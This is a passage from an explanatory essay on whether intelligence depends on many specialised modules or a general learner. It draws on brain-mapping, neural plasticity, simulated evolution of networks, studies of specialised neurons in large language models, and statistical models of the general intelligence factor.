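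There is also a theoretical reason to expect areas to increase more slowly than neurons. Changeux and colleagues cite a prediction that the number of modules in the cortex should grow with the square root of the number of neurons, because long connections use more resources. In a simplified version of the argument, each neuron can send one long fibre and every area needs a direct link to every other. An area of 100 neurons can then reach at most about 100 other areas, so a brain of 10,000 neurons can have about 100 areas. A brain with 100 times as many neurons, one million, can have only about ten times as many areas, or 1,000.

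Changeux and colleagues consider the human and macaque counts consistent with this prediction. Humans do have more areas, but far fewer than predicted. By their figures, a human brain has 87 billion neurons and a macaque brain 6.4 billion, a ratio of about 13.6. The square root of 13.6 is about 3.7, which would give humans around 475 areas instead of 180. This is a rough test, because the neuron counts are for whole brains and the two maps used different methods. But if the theory is correct, its modules are probably not the areas marked on brain maps.

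Laramée and Boire discuss a more radical claim by the neuroscientist Paul Manger, that the number of subdivisions in the brain changes only when evolution produces a new order of mammals, such as the rodents or the primates. All the species in an order should then have the same areas, however large their brains are. In support, Manger cites studies of visual areas in carnivores and of touch and movement areas in primates. Comparisons of rodents show a common plan across species whose brains differ in size by a factor of 200, but the researchers also reported differences in the number of areas. Nobody had tested the claim thoroughly when Laramée and Boire wrote. If Manger is right, humans and macaques have the same areas, and the number of areas explains none of the difference between them.

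Some of the divisions visible on a brain map may do nothing useful. Many Old World monkeys have clear stripes in the visual cortex, each made up of neurons that respond mainly to one eye. According to Mahon, most New World monkeys have only rudimentary stripes but see about as well.

### Neurons as an alternative measure

Brain size is an even worse guide to intelligence than the number of areas. Elephants' brains weigh up to 6 kilograms and sperm whales' brains up to 9, compared with about 1.4 for humans. Brain size relative to body size is not much better. By one common measure of it, capuchin monkeys score higher than chimpanzees, though many researchers consider chimpanzees more intelligent.

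The number of neurons in the cortex gives a more plausible ranking. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid of loose cell nuclei, staining the neurons' nuclei and counting a sample. Mahon gives estimates of 12 to 16 billion cortical neurons for humans and 6 to 11 billion for large-brained species such as whales and elephants. Primates pack neurons more tightly than most other mammals as their brains grow, and the human total is about what one would expect for a primate with a brain our size.

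Changeux and colleagues also cite evidence that species with more cortical neurons do better on tests of thinking. Such comparisons are difficult, because a test that suits an animal with hands may not suit one with a trunk. Still, the number of neurons tracks the difference in intelligence between humans and macaques better than the number of areas does, because it differs greatly between the two species.

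This lends some support to the view that a general design becomes more capable as it gets larger. It does not refute Hanson, because extra neurons could hold more modules within each area. A cortex with 3,600 modules, for example, would have an average of ten in each of the 360 areas across its two hemispheres. But the evidence for thousands of modules would then have to come from a source other than the map.

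### What separates humans from other apes

Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees depends on what changed after their ancestors separated. New brain areas, more neurons and a better ability to accumulate culture are all possible explanations, and each has different implications for the dispute.

Many new areas, each adding a separate skill, would help Hanson's case most, but there is little evidence for them. Macaques are much more distant relatives of humans than chimpanzees are, so the difference between 129 and 180 areas is a poor guide to what happened in the human line. According to the more recent studies that Mahon reviews, human frontal lobes are about as large as one would expect in a great ape with a human-sized brain, though they once looked like the best evidence for special human machinery. This also weakens Yudkowsky's argument, since he cited the unusual size of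 the human prefrontal cortex. The genetic evidence also suggests that humans share the general primate plan. Changeux and colleagues find no single gene that could account for language, and they put most weight on changes in how genes are regulated. Humans do, however, have extra copies of a few genes that affect the growth of the cortex.

An increase in neurons is much better documented. The largest ape brains weigh 500 to 600 grams, less than half as much as ours. Human neurons also have more connections. In one part of the temporal lobe, Mahon reports about 4,850 per neuron in humans, 3,550 in gorillas and 2,885 in chimpanzees. If this growth explains most of the difference in intelligence, evolution made our ancestors much smarter mainly by enlarging an existing design. That would support Sutton's emphasis on computation more than Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight. It would also mean that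 a large gain in ability does not require thousands of separate improvements, which is a problem for Hanson's view unless the larger brain then acquired many modules by learning.

Hanson's own explanation is culture, and a small improvement in the ability to pass on innovations can indeed have a large effect. Suppose each generation adds ten useful skills and its children learn 90 per cent of everything it knows. The total levels off at 100 skills, because by then each generation loses as many as it adds. If children learn 99 per cent instead, the total levels off at 1,000, ten times as many, even though each child is only a slightly better learner.

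Several features of human development fit this explanation. A chimpanzee's brain completes about 40 per cent of its growth before birth and a human's only about 28 per cent, so more of the human brain's growth takes place while the child is learning from other people. The rapid production of new connections around birth lasts about four months in macaques and about three years in humans. Changeux and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave rhesus monkeys the human version of MCPH1, a gene that helps control brain size. The monkeys' brains matured more slowly, and their working memory improved. The experiment did not test culture, but it suggests that one genetic change can lengthen development and improve an ability that many tasks require.

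If culture explains most of the difference, Hanson is right that human ability consists largely of accumulated content. But the change that made the accumulation possible could still have been a small improvement to a general learner, and a designer who found a similar improvement might gain just as much. Larger brains may also have been necessary to store what children learned. But brain size was probably not the only factor. *Homo floresiensis*, a human species that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain about as large as a chimpanzee's, yet Mahon reports that it made sophisticated tools.

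## Whether specialised parts must be designed or arise through learning

An adult brain has areas that specialise in faces or language, but mapping them doesn't reveal whether each area evolved for its task or started out much like the others and specialised through learning. If they specialised through learning, Hanson's thousands of modules could all come from the single good learner that his critics emphasise.

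### Brain areas that take on new work

Ferrets have very immature brains at birth, so surgeons can redirect nerve fibres that are still growing. In an experiment published in 2000, Sharma and colleagues made fibres from the eyes grow into the auditory pathway, so the cortex that normally processes sound received signals from the retina instead. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do.

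In a companion study, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested what the animals experienced. Each ferret had one rewired hemisphere and one normal one, and learned to go to one side for a reward after a sound and to the other side after a light that only the normal hemisphere could detect. When a light later appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, the ferrets mostly went to the side they had learned for light.

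Cannell, in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, concludes that auditory cortex can become visual cortex "just by receiving visual data". He accepts that it doesn't work quite as well as normal visual cortex, and suggests that crude surgery may be to blame. But auditory cortex may also have some inborn wiring that suits sound better than sight, and the result is consistent with both explanations. Seeing and hearing are also fairly similar tasks, since both involve finding patterns in signals from a sense organ.

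Larger changes occur in blind people. In the 1990s, brain scans showed that people who had been blind from an early age used their visual cortex when they read Braille. Magnetic pulses that briefly disrupted this area caused them to make mistakes, but the same pulses did not cause mistakes in sighted people feeling raised letters. Doctors also described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides, although she could still feel the dots.

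In 2011 Bedny and colleagues found that part of the visual cortex in people blind from birth responds more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. If evolution built the area only for sight, this is harder to explain than the ferret result, because grammar has very little in common with detecting edges. Cannell adds the case of blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes, which they process mostly in cortex that sighted people use for vision.

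The best evidence that learning can create a specialised area comes from reading. Literate people have a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to words in any script they can read. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time very few people could read, so evolution cannot have built this area for reading. In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, including ten who had never learned to read and 22 who had learned only as adults. The better people could read, the more strongly the area responded to written words, even if they had learned late. A few years of lessons can therefore give the brain a new module, which fits Hanson's emphasis on culture.

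### What the brain fixes in advance

The reading area appears in nearly the same place in everyone, which is odd if learning creates it. Saygin and colleagues offered an explanation in 2016, after scanning children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. At five, the future reading area did not yet respond more strongly to words than to other things, but its connections to the rest of the brain were already distinctive enough for the researchers to predict where each child's reading area would develop. These early connections seem to determine where the area will be, and practice at reading then makes it specialise in words.

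Face areas may also depend on experience. Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues raised three macaques that never saw a face, because their caretakers wore welding masks. In 2017 they reported that these monkeys had not developed the usual face areas. The monkeys did have areas that responded to hands, which they had seen often, and they tended to look at hands in pictures where other monkeys looked at faces. This is a serious problem for the idea of an inborn face module, though the sample was small.

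In 2008 Sugita reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces still preferred looking at faces over other objects when they first saw both. In 2020 Ratan Murty and colleagues gave people blind from birth 3D-printed faces to feel, and found that a brain region in roughly the same place as sighted people's face area responded preferentially to faces. Humans, at least, can therefore develop a face area without ever seeing a face.

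An inherited layout could explain most of this even if no description of a face is inherited. Newborn monkeys already have a rough map in their visual cortex, with some parts receiving detailed signals from the centre of the gaze and others coarser signals from the edges. Monkeys and people look straight at faces, so they would naturally learn to recognise them in a part that handles fine detail from the centre. Cannell needs this kind of inborn layout to explain why specialised areas are in the same places in everyone.

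Kvalsund and Lepperød describe another objection to inborn modules, which comes from the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson. He argued that the brain reuses the same regions for many purposes. Such a region is unlikely to evolve wiring for just one purpose or to stay cut off from other information. It would therefore fit Fodor's definition of a module poorly, though it would be a good example of a module in the looser sense of a part that is not fully general.

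### Sharp borders from smooth gradients

Many properties of brain tissue change gradually across a region, yet the finished region may have distinct parts, and it is not obvious where the borders between them come from. One explanation is that cells develop differently above and below certain concentrations of a chemical. Another comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who showed that competition between neighbours can create repeating patterns, such as a cheetah's spots. According to MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete combined a gradient with local competition in 2025 and found that modules form by themselves, a principle they call peak selection.

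The main example is grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places that form an evenly spaced triangular grid across the floor. The cells' properties change smoothly along the brain region that contains them, but their grid spacing changes in jumps, so the cells form a few groups, each with its own spacing.

In the model, every cell interacts with its neighbours in two ways. One interaction is the same everywhere and allows only certain spacings, much as a guitar string can vibrate only at certain frequencies. The other changes gradually along the tissue and favours a slightly wider spacing at each step. At each place, the network settles on the allowed spacing that the two interactions together support most strongly.

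Suppose, to simplify, that the allowed spacings are 30, 40 and 60 centimetres, that the favoured spacing rises smoothly from 30 to 60 along the tissue, and that the network always settles on the nearest allowed value. The actual spacing is then 30 until the favoured spacing passes 35, 40 until it passes 50, and 60 after that. The tissue has three modules with sharp borders, although none of its underlying properties changes suddenly.

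*Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells* presents an earlier model that also began with a smooth gradient and links between nearby cells. The paper compares the cells to oscillators that synchronise when the links between them are strong enough. In a seminar summary, Chandra describes peak selection as a general mechanism and reports that it fits existing data on grid cells better than existing models.

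Sci-Art Lab reports another prediction, that the number of modules stays the same when the whole system grows. In the example above, if the tissue were twice as long but the favoured spacing still ran from 30 to 60, there would still be three modules, each about twice as long. If cortical areas form this way, a brain could grow much larger without gaining many new areas, which is roughly how human brains differ from macaque brains.

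That condition is doubtful, because all grid-cell modules do the same job at different scales, while a face area and a language area do different jobs. Peak selection therefore explains the borders between modules better than it explains their specialities. Some evidence suggests that developing cortex has the conditions peak selection needs. Research combining theory with experiments found that early patterns of activity arise from a balance between exciting nearby cells and suppressing those further away (Medical Xpress, 2024). Rules this simple would take up little of the genome, which Cannell argues is too small to list the brain's connections.

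### Networks that evolve in a computer

Researchers cannot watch a brain evolve, so they simulate a simplified form of evolution on small networks. A program starts with random networks, scores each one on a task, and copies the best with random changes. It then repeats the scoring and copying for thousands of generations.

Networks that evolve to do a task that stays the same usually don't end up modular. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* explains that even a network that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because extra connections between them improve its score. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon prevented this by changing the goal every so often but building each new goal from the same smaller goals. For example, a network might have to report whether an image has objects on both the left and the right, and later whether it has one on either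 side. Both tasks involve checking each side, and the networks evolved a module for each check. When the goal changed, only the connections between the modules had to change.

Changing goals also made evolution much faster. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) proposed a mechanism for this speed-up in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

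However, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* points out that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and not in every type of network. Nobody knows how many natural environments change in the way the effect requires. Bacteria from changeable environments tend to have more modular metabolisms, which fits the theory but could have other causes. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes a cause that doesn't require changing goals. An organism often has to produce a new pattern of gene activity in one part of its body while keeping the old pattern elsewhere, and separate modules stop the new pattern from interfering with the old one.

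Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a simpler explanation in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. Connections in a brain take up space and energy, so perhaps evolution favours modules because they need less wiring. The researchers evolved networks to detect whether an eight-pixel image had an object on both sides. In half of the trials, selection depended only on accuracy. In the other half, it also favoured shorter connections, although connection length counted only a quarter of the time.

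They compared the results using *Q*, a standard measure of modularity. *Q* is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share expected if the same number of connections were placed at random. After 25,000 generations, the typical *Q* was 0.42 with a penalty on connections and 0.18 without one. The two sides of the image ended up in separate modules in 56 per cent of the trials with a penalty and in none of the trials without one.

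The typical network that evolved with a connection cost gave the right answer every time, while the typical network that evolved without one was right 98 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the task from "both sides" to "either side", networks that had evolved with a cost typically adapted in 3 generations and the others in 65. Connection costs made networks more modular even on a task that doesn't divide into parts, such as reporting whether any four pixels are on, though the effect was smaller.

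Clune and colleagues also searched for the best possible network at each level of modularity and amount of wiring, and found perfect networks at almost every level, so good performance on this task does not require modules. Pressure towards simple wiring makes it easier for evolution to find a good network and to change it later. The story of the watchmakers is similar, since their finished watches were equally good.

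Connection costs can also produce modules within modules. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, found that when a task had this nested structure, networks evolved it only if there was a connection cost. All of these networks are tiny, so they show what can produce modules but don't establish what produced them in the human brain.

### When separate wiring leads to separate work

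A high *Q* means only that a network's connections form clusters, so Clune and colleagues had to check separately whether the clusters did different jobs.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two networks of 100 neurons each and showed each network a different handwritten digit. Together, the networks had to output the first digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. The work could be divided by having each network recognise its own digit and send the other only whether that digit was odd or even.

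The researchers varied *p*, the share of possible connections between the two networks that actually existed. In this set-up, *Q* depends only on *p*:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

*Q* is 0.5, its highest possible value, when there are no connections between the two networks, and 0 when every connection is present. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when *p* fell below 0.01, which means fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. Even at a *Q* of 0.35, which looks fairly modular, the two networks could be almost completely mixed in what they did.

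In a later paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) again found that separate wiring does not generally guarantee specialisation. Counting the brain's modules from a wiring diagram may therefore be unreliable.

Conversely, specialisation can appear in a network that has no separate wiring. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, trained networks on complex tasks, such as ones where the right response depends on the context. Groups of specialised neurons formed only if the input was low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers could describe it. With a richer input, the same neurons could serve several contexts. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, studied networks that save energy and worked out mathematically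 when each neuron should represent one variable and when it should mix several. The answer depends on the range of values that occur, and the variables do not have to be statistically independent for neurons to specialise.

Learned modules need not match the tasks that people set. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (2023) describes studies of networks that learned many tasks at once and formed modules for patterns of activity shared by several tasks. Damaging one of these modules affected only the tasks that used it. These modules are close to what Hanson means by the term, except that no programmer or gene had to specify them.

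### Specialised neurons in language models

Language models are a much larger test, because they handle thousands of tasks and their designers don't normally assign parts to particular subjects. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) set out to learn which features of the human brain are essential to intelligence and which are accidents of evolution. Having two hemispheres probably isn't essential, since people who lose one to surgery early in life can develop almost normally. Having separate networks for language and different kinds of reasoning might be essential, since virtually every healthy brain has them. If a very different kind of system developed the same division, that would suggest the division is useful in itself.

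The six models tested had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks came from four domains that each depend on a different network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. In one pair, the next word should be "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table".

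To find the neurons that mattered for a task, they used a method called attribution patching. It gives each neuron a score for each pair of questions:

score = (activity on the first question − activity on the second) × effect on the answer

The last term estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron became slightly more active. Suppose one neuron has an activity of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and an effect of 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. Another neuron might go from 1 to 6 but have an effect of only 0.01, which gives it a score of 0.05. The first neuron has more influence on the choice of verb, even though the second neuron's activity changes more. The method is quick because it scores every neuron at once, but it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in activity.

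Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores for all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 per model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If each list has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 460 neurons within a domain and 120 across domains.

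Grouping the tasks by overlap alone, without telling the program about the domains, produced groups that matched the four domains well. The match scored 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Groups based on similar wording scored 0.39 at best, so shared vocabulary explains only part of the result. Most of the specialised neurons for all four domains lay side by side in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in the early layers.

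### Switching the neurons off

A high score is only an estimate, so Han and colleagues also interfered with the neurons. They took the highest-scoring neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and gave those neurons the activity they would have had on the opposite version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 when they belonged to different domains.

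| Domain of the altered neurons | Number of tasks | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain (percentage points) | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The effect varies more across domains than the overall average suggests. Formal reasoning, which shows the largest effect, has 20 tasks and so supplies about two thirds of the within-domain comparisons. If each domain counted equally, the average fall would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between tasks inside and outside the domain was not statistically significant.

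The size of the falls also depends on the method. Giving a neuron its activity from the opposite question pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which is worse than silencing the neuron. In one of the models, the researchers instead set the neurons to their average activity. The fall was then 8.0 points rather than 32.9 within formal reasoning, and 1.8 rather than 14.9 within physical reasoning. The pattern across domains was the same, but the model still performed fairly well without its most specialised neurons.

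Han and colleagues illustrated the specialisation by asking one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they switched off its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they switched off its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote good English but got the physics wrong. This resembles the double dissociations that neuropsychologists look for in patients with brain damage. For this example, the researchers switched off the top 5 per cent of neurons to make the effect visible in a single answer.

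### The comparison with GPT-2

Han and colleagues also ran their analysis on a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They counted a pair of questions as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. GPT-2 scored 77 per cent on language but between 3 and 9 per cent on the three kinds of reasoning. It did worse than chance on reasoning because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions.

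GPT-2 showed only weak specialisation, almost all of it from language. The other three domains did not separate from each other. This is good evidence that the method does not find modules simply because of how the researchers wrote the questions. It is weaker evidence that reasoning depends on modules. A model that cannot do arithmetic has no arithmetic neurons to find, whether or not capable models keep theirs separate. The larger models also had far more training, so they differ from GPT-2 in many ways besides specialisation.

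### Why a language model would divide the work

Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation in these models prevents interference. A popular explanation for specialised brain areas is that they save energy, because only a few neurons have to be active at a time. Han and colleagues point out that this can't explain their result, since nothing in the models' training penalises active neurons.

To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to follow the grammar, rule out suspects, guess motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons handled all of this at once, the signals might get mixed up. Sharing neurons could also slow down learning, because when training adjusts a neuron to improve the model's arithmetic, the change may damage anything else the neuron does. Tasks that need similar calculations, such as adding numbers written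 in digits and adding numbers written in words, can share neurons with much less risk.

This explanation is plausible, and *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* applies the same reasoning to genes. But Han and colleagues did not test it, for example by changing the amount of interference and measuring the effect on specialisation. Another possible cause is that developers usually train language models with a small penalty on large weights, which may work a little like the penalty on connections in Clune's simulations.

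The comparison with the brain is also not fully independent, because language models learn from text that people wrote. If human brains treat physics and gossip as separate subjects, people probably write about them separately too, and a model could learn the division from their text.

### How far the specialisation goes

The main results concern the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, and the specialisation fades as the lists get longer. Overlap within domains is 5.4 times as high as overlap across them for the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, but only 1.4 times as high for the top 5 per cent. Longer lists overlap more for purely mathematical reasons, but switching off the neurons leads to a similar conclusion. In the model the researchers tested this way, altering the top 5 per cent for one task reduced accuracy by 43 points on tasks in the same domain and by nearly 17 on the rest. A language model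 therefore seems to have a small group of specialised neurons among many more that help with a wide range of tasks, an arrangement broadly similar to the brain's.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used a related method and found a weaker division. They compared five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five that use language for something else, such as naming a capital city or keeping track of which box contains an apple. They looked for each task's circuit in five models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. A circuit was the smallest set of connections that could do at least 85 per cent as well as the whole model when they disrupted all the other connections.

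These models had no single language circuit comparable to the brain's language network. The circuits for the five tasks about form typically shared only 15 per cent of their connections, while circuits from different groups shared 11 per cent. However, when Hanna and colleagues used one task's circuit to perform another task, circuits for form did better on other tasks about form than on the rest, so two circuits can apparently do similar work with mostly different connections.

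These findings conflict less with Han's than they appear to. Hanna and colleagues put reasoning, world knowledge and keeping track of objects into one group, so they could not have found separate modules for each. They also looked at whole circuits, which contained up to 3 per cent of a model's connections, not just the most important neurons. The ratio of 15 to 11 is about 1.4, the same as Han's ratio for the longest lists.

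Both teams decided in advance which tasks belonged together. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so some of their assignments to brain networks are educated guesses. Seven of their nine physical tasks also share a format, two worked examples followed by a new case, which may explain some of the overlap.

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the domains instead of choosing them themselves. They recorded how active each neuron in three Qwen models was on a large collection of texts. The program then sorted the neurons and texts into matching groups, so that each group of neurons was especially active on its own group of texts. It moved one neuron or text at a time to a group where it improved the result, and stopped when no move helped.

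Most of the groups made sense to a human reader. With ten groups, one was for programming and another for writing. With 20, the writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing. In the largest model, a simple classifier given only how active each of 15 groups was identified a text's category about 82 per cent of the time.

But the program would have sorted the neurons into groups even if the model had no modules, because the researchers chose the number of groups and required every neuron to belong to exactly one. The scoring also favoured groups of similar size. The researchers did not switch off any groups to see which abilities suffered. The results are therefore good evidence that different subjects activate different neurons, but poor evidence of how many modules a model has. Neither this study nor Han's can show whether a language model contains the thousands of modules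 Hanson would expect.

Some specialisation may depend on what a model is doing at the time. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) told a model to concentrate on one subject, such as numbers or social life, and used its internal activity to predict brain scans of people listening to stories or reading. The instruction made predictions relatively better for the brain regions associated with that subject but hardly changed overall accuracy. Irrelevant instructions, such as to be an expert in repairing old typewriters, did not have the same effect. An instruction does not change a model's parameters, so the model must already have had the relevant abilities and only changed how much it used each one.

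### Whether specialisation makes a system more capable

Specialisation could be a side effect of learning many things well, so none of this proves that specialised parts make language models capable. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, discouraging specialisation in one, and compare their abilities. Hanna and colleagues suggest that if models that keep language and reasoning apart still reason badly, then keeping them apart is not enough to reason well.

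Smaller networks offer some evidence that modules help. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with a penalty based on the kind of random noise found in real neurons. The networks developed modular connections, became more robust and got better at combining familiar elements in new ways. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* describes how a modular network can learn something new while forgetting less of what it already knows. In both cases, a general pressure on the whole network produced the modules without anyone designing them individually.

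## Whether a general factor of intelligence needs a general mechanism

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. For example, people with large vocabularies are usually better than average at working out which shape completes a pattern. This is surprising if the mind consists of thousands of separate modules, because a person could have excellent modules for words and poor ones for shapes. A single mechanism that works better in some people than in others would be a simpler explanation.

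In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed the pattern to a general factor, which became known as *g*. Researchers now use the term for a statistical summary. They give many people a varied set of tests, measure how closely each pair of tests correlates, and find the weighted total of all the tests that accounts for the most variation between people. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share at about 40 per cent, and the psychologist Ian Deary, writing in *The Psychologist*, at 40 to 50 per cent.

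Hanson replies that *g* would appear even if modules varied independently, meaning that a person with a good module for one job was no more likely to have a good one for another. He assumes only that most tasks use many modules. He is right about the mathematics, which is more than a century old.

### Thomson's sampling model

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised by 1914 that test scores did not require a general cause, as Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn explain in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). He imagined a mind made of many small elements, called bonds, which could be inherited traits, pieces of information, practised skills or habits of thought. In his model, each test draws on a sample of bonds, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

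Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and the quality of each varies from person to person independently of the rest. Each test draws on a random third of them, and a person's score is the total quality of the elements used.

1. Each test uses about 333 elements.
2. Any two tests share about a third of a third of the elements, or 111.
3. The shared elements affect both scores equally, and the others are unrelated. The correlation is therefore 111/333, or about 0.33.
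4. With ten such tests, the best single summary (the first component) accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.33)/10 of the variation, or about 40 per cent. The 1 is a test's correlation with itself, and the other nine terms are its correlations with the remaining tests.

The result is close to what real tests give, even though no element in this mind is general, in the sense of being used by all ten tests. The chance that a particular element is general is 1 in 59,049, so a mind with 1,000 elements will almost certainly have none. Three or four of the ten tests use a typical element, which is what Hanson means by a module that is not fully general.

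The model also works for tests of different breadth. If one test uses a share *p* of the elements and another a share *q*, they correlate at about √(*p* × *q*). For example, a test that uses half of the elements and one that uses a fifth correlate at about √0.1, or about 0.32.

However, the match with real data depends on the assumption that each test uses a third of the elements. The first component would account for only 19 per cent of the variation if each test used a tenth of them, and 55 per cent if each used half. Nobody has counted the elements in a mind or measured the share that a test uses. The calculation therefore shows that independent modules could produce a *g* of the right size, but it does not predict that size.

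The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that if every test in a set correlates positively with every other, algebra guarantees a general factor that correlates positively with all of them. In 1,000 random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variation on average. Shalizi also analysed measurements of car models and found that the leading factor was roughly the car's size. This factor was a useful summary of the measurements, but no single part of a car produces its size.

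### Objections to the sampling model

Shalizi also wrote that intelligence tests correlate because their designers make them correlate. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to that essay, points out that many designers paid no attention to *g* and still got positive correlations. In one battery of 29 subtests, every correlation was positive, from 0.046 to 0.728. This is a good answer to the charge that *g* comes from the choice of tests, but it does not count against Thomson, whose model produces positive correlations whoever designs the tests.

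In *A gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson assumed what he wanted to explain. Tredoux argues that because any bond can in principle help with any test, each one is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson only replaced one large *g* with many little ones. The objection is fair if "general" means available to any task. But the dispute here is about whether one mechanism is mainly responsible for the general factor, and Thomson's bonds are many independent elements.

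Tredoux's objection about complexity is more serious. Thomson's simple sampling model adds up the elements' contributions as if they could all work at once. Hard problems often have steps that depend on earlier steps, so something has to divide up the task, prevent the elements from all working on the same part, and combine the results. The model leaves out this coordination, and people may differ in how well they do it. If so, both the organisation of the parts and their quality contribute to *g*.

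Some findings are also hard to explain if *g* arises because tests draw on shared elements. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, although narrow tests should use few elements. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards are obviously similar tasks, yet scores on them often correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also impair one ability and spare the rest, but if abilities shared elements at random, it should lower many scores a little.

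Most of these problems concern the assumption that tests draw their elements at random, and Hanson does not need that assumption. A vocabulary test presumably uses more language modules than a test with shapes. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory* describes a more realistic version, in which each task brings together a temporary group of brain regions and the groups overlap. Tests that need similar operations would then form clusters, as they do in real data, while still correlating with tests in other clusters.

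### Mutualism and process overlap

Abilities might also start out independent and become correlated because they help each other grow. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this account, called mutualism, in 2006. For example, a child who knows more words can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, which in turn helps the child work out the meanings of more words.

In a simplified version with two abilities, *a* and *b* are the levels that a person's vocabulary and reasoning would reach without any help from each other. If each ability gains a fifth of the other's final level, the final levels are:

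vocabulary = *a* + 0.2 × reasoning

reasoning = *b* + 0.2 × vocabulary

If *a* and *b* are independent and vary equally from person to person, the final levels correlate at 2 × 0.2/(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.38. This is slightly higher than the correlation in Thomson's example, even though the two abilities share no parts.

Researchers can test mutualism by following people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* used data from 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies made larger gains in reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model in which *g* drove both abilities. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same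 pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. The study also used simulations to check that data of this kind could have favoured the rival models if those had been correct.

This is the best evidence that abilities interact, but it covers only two abilities. Nobody randomly assigned children to learn more words, so a stimulating home could have improved both. Interaction may also strengthen correlations that began for another reason.

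Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model. According to the theory, every test uses some specialised processes and some executive ones, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction. Executive processes are involved in many more tests than specialised ones, so they produce most of the correlation between tests. There are several executive processes, none of which is *g* by itself.

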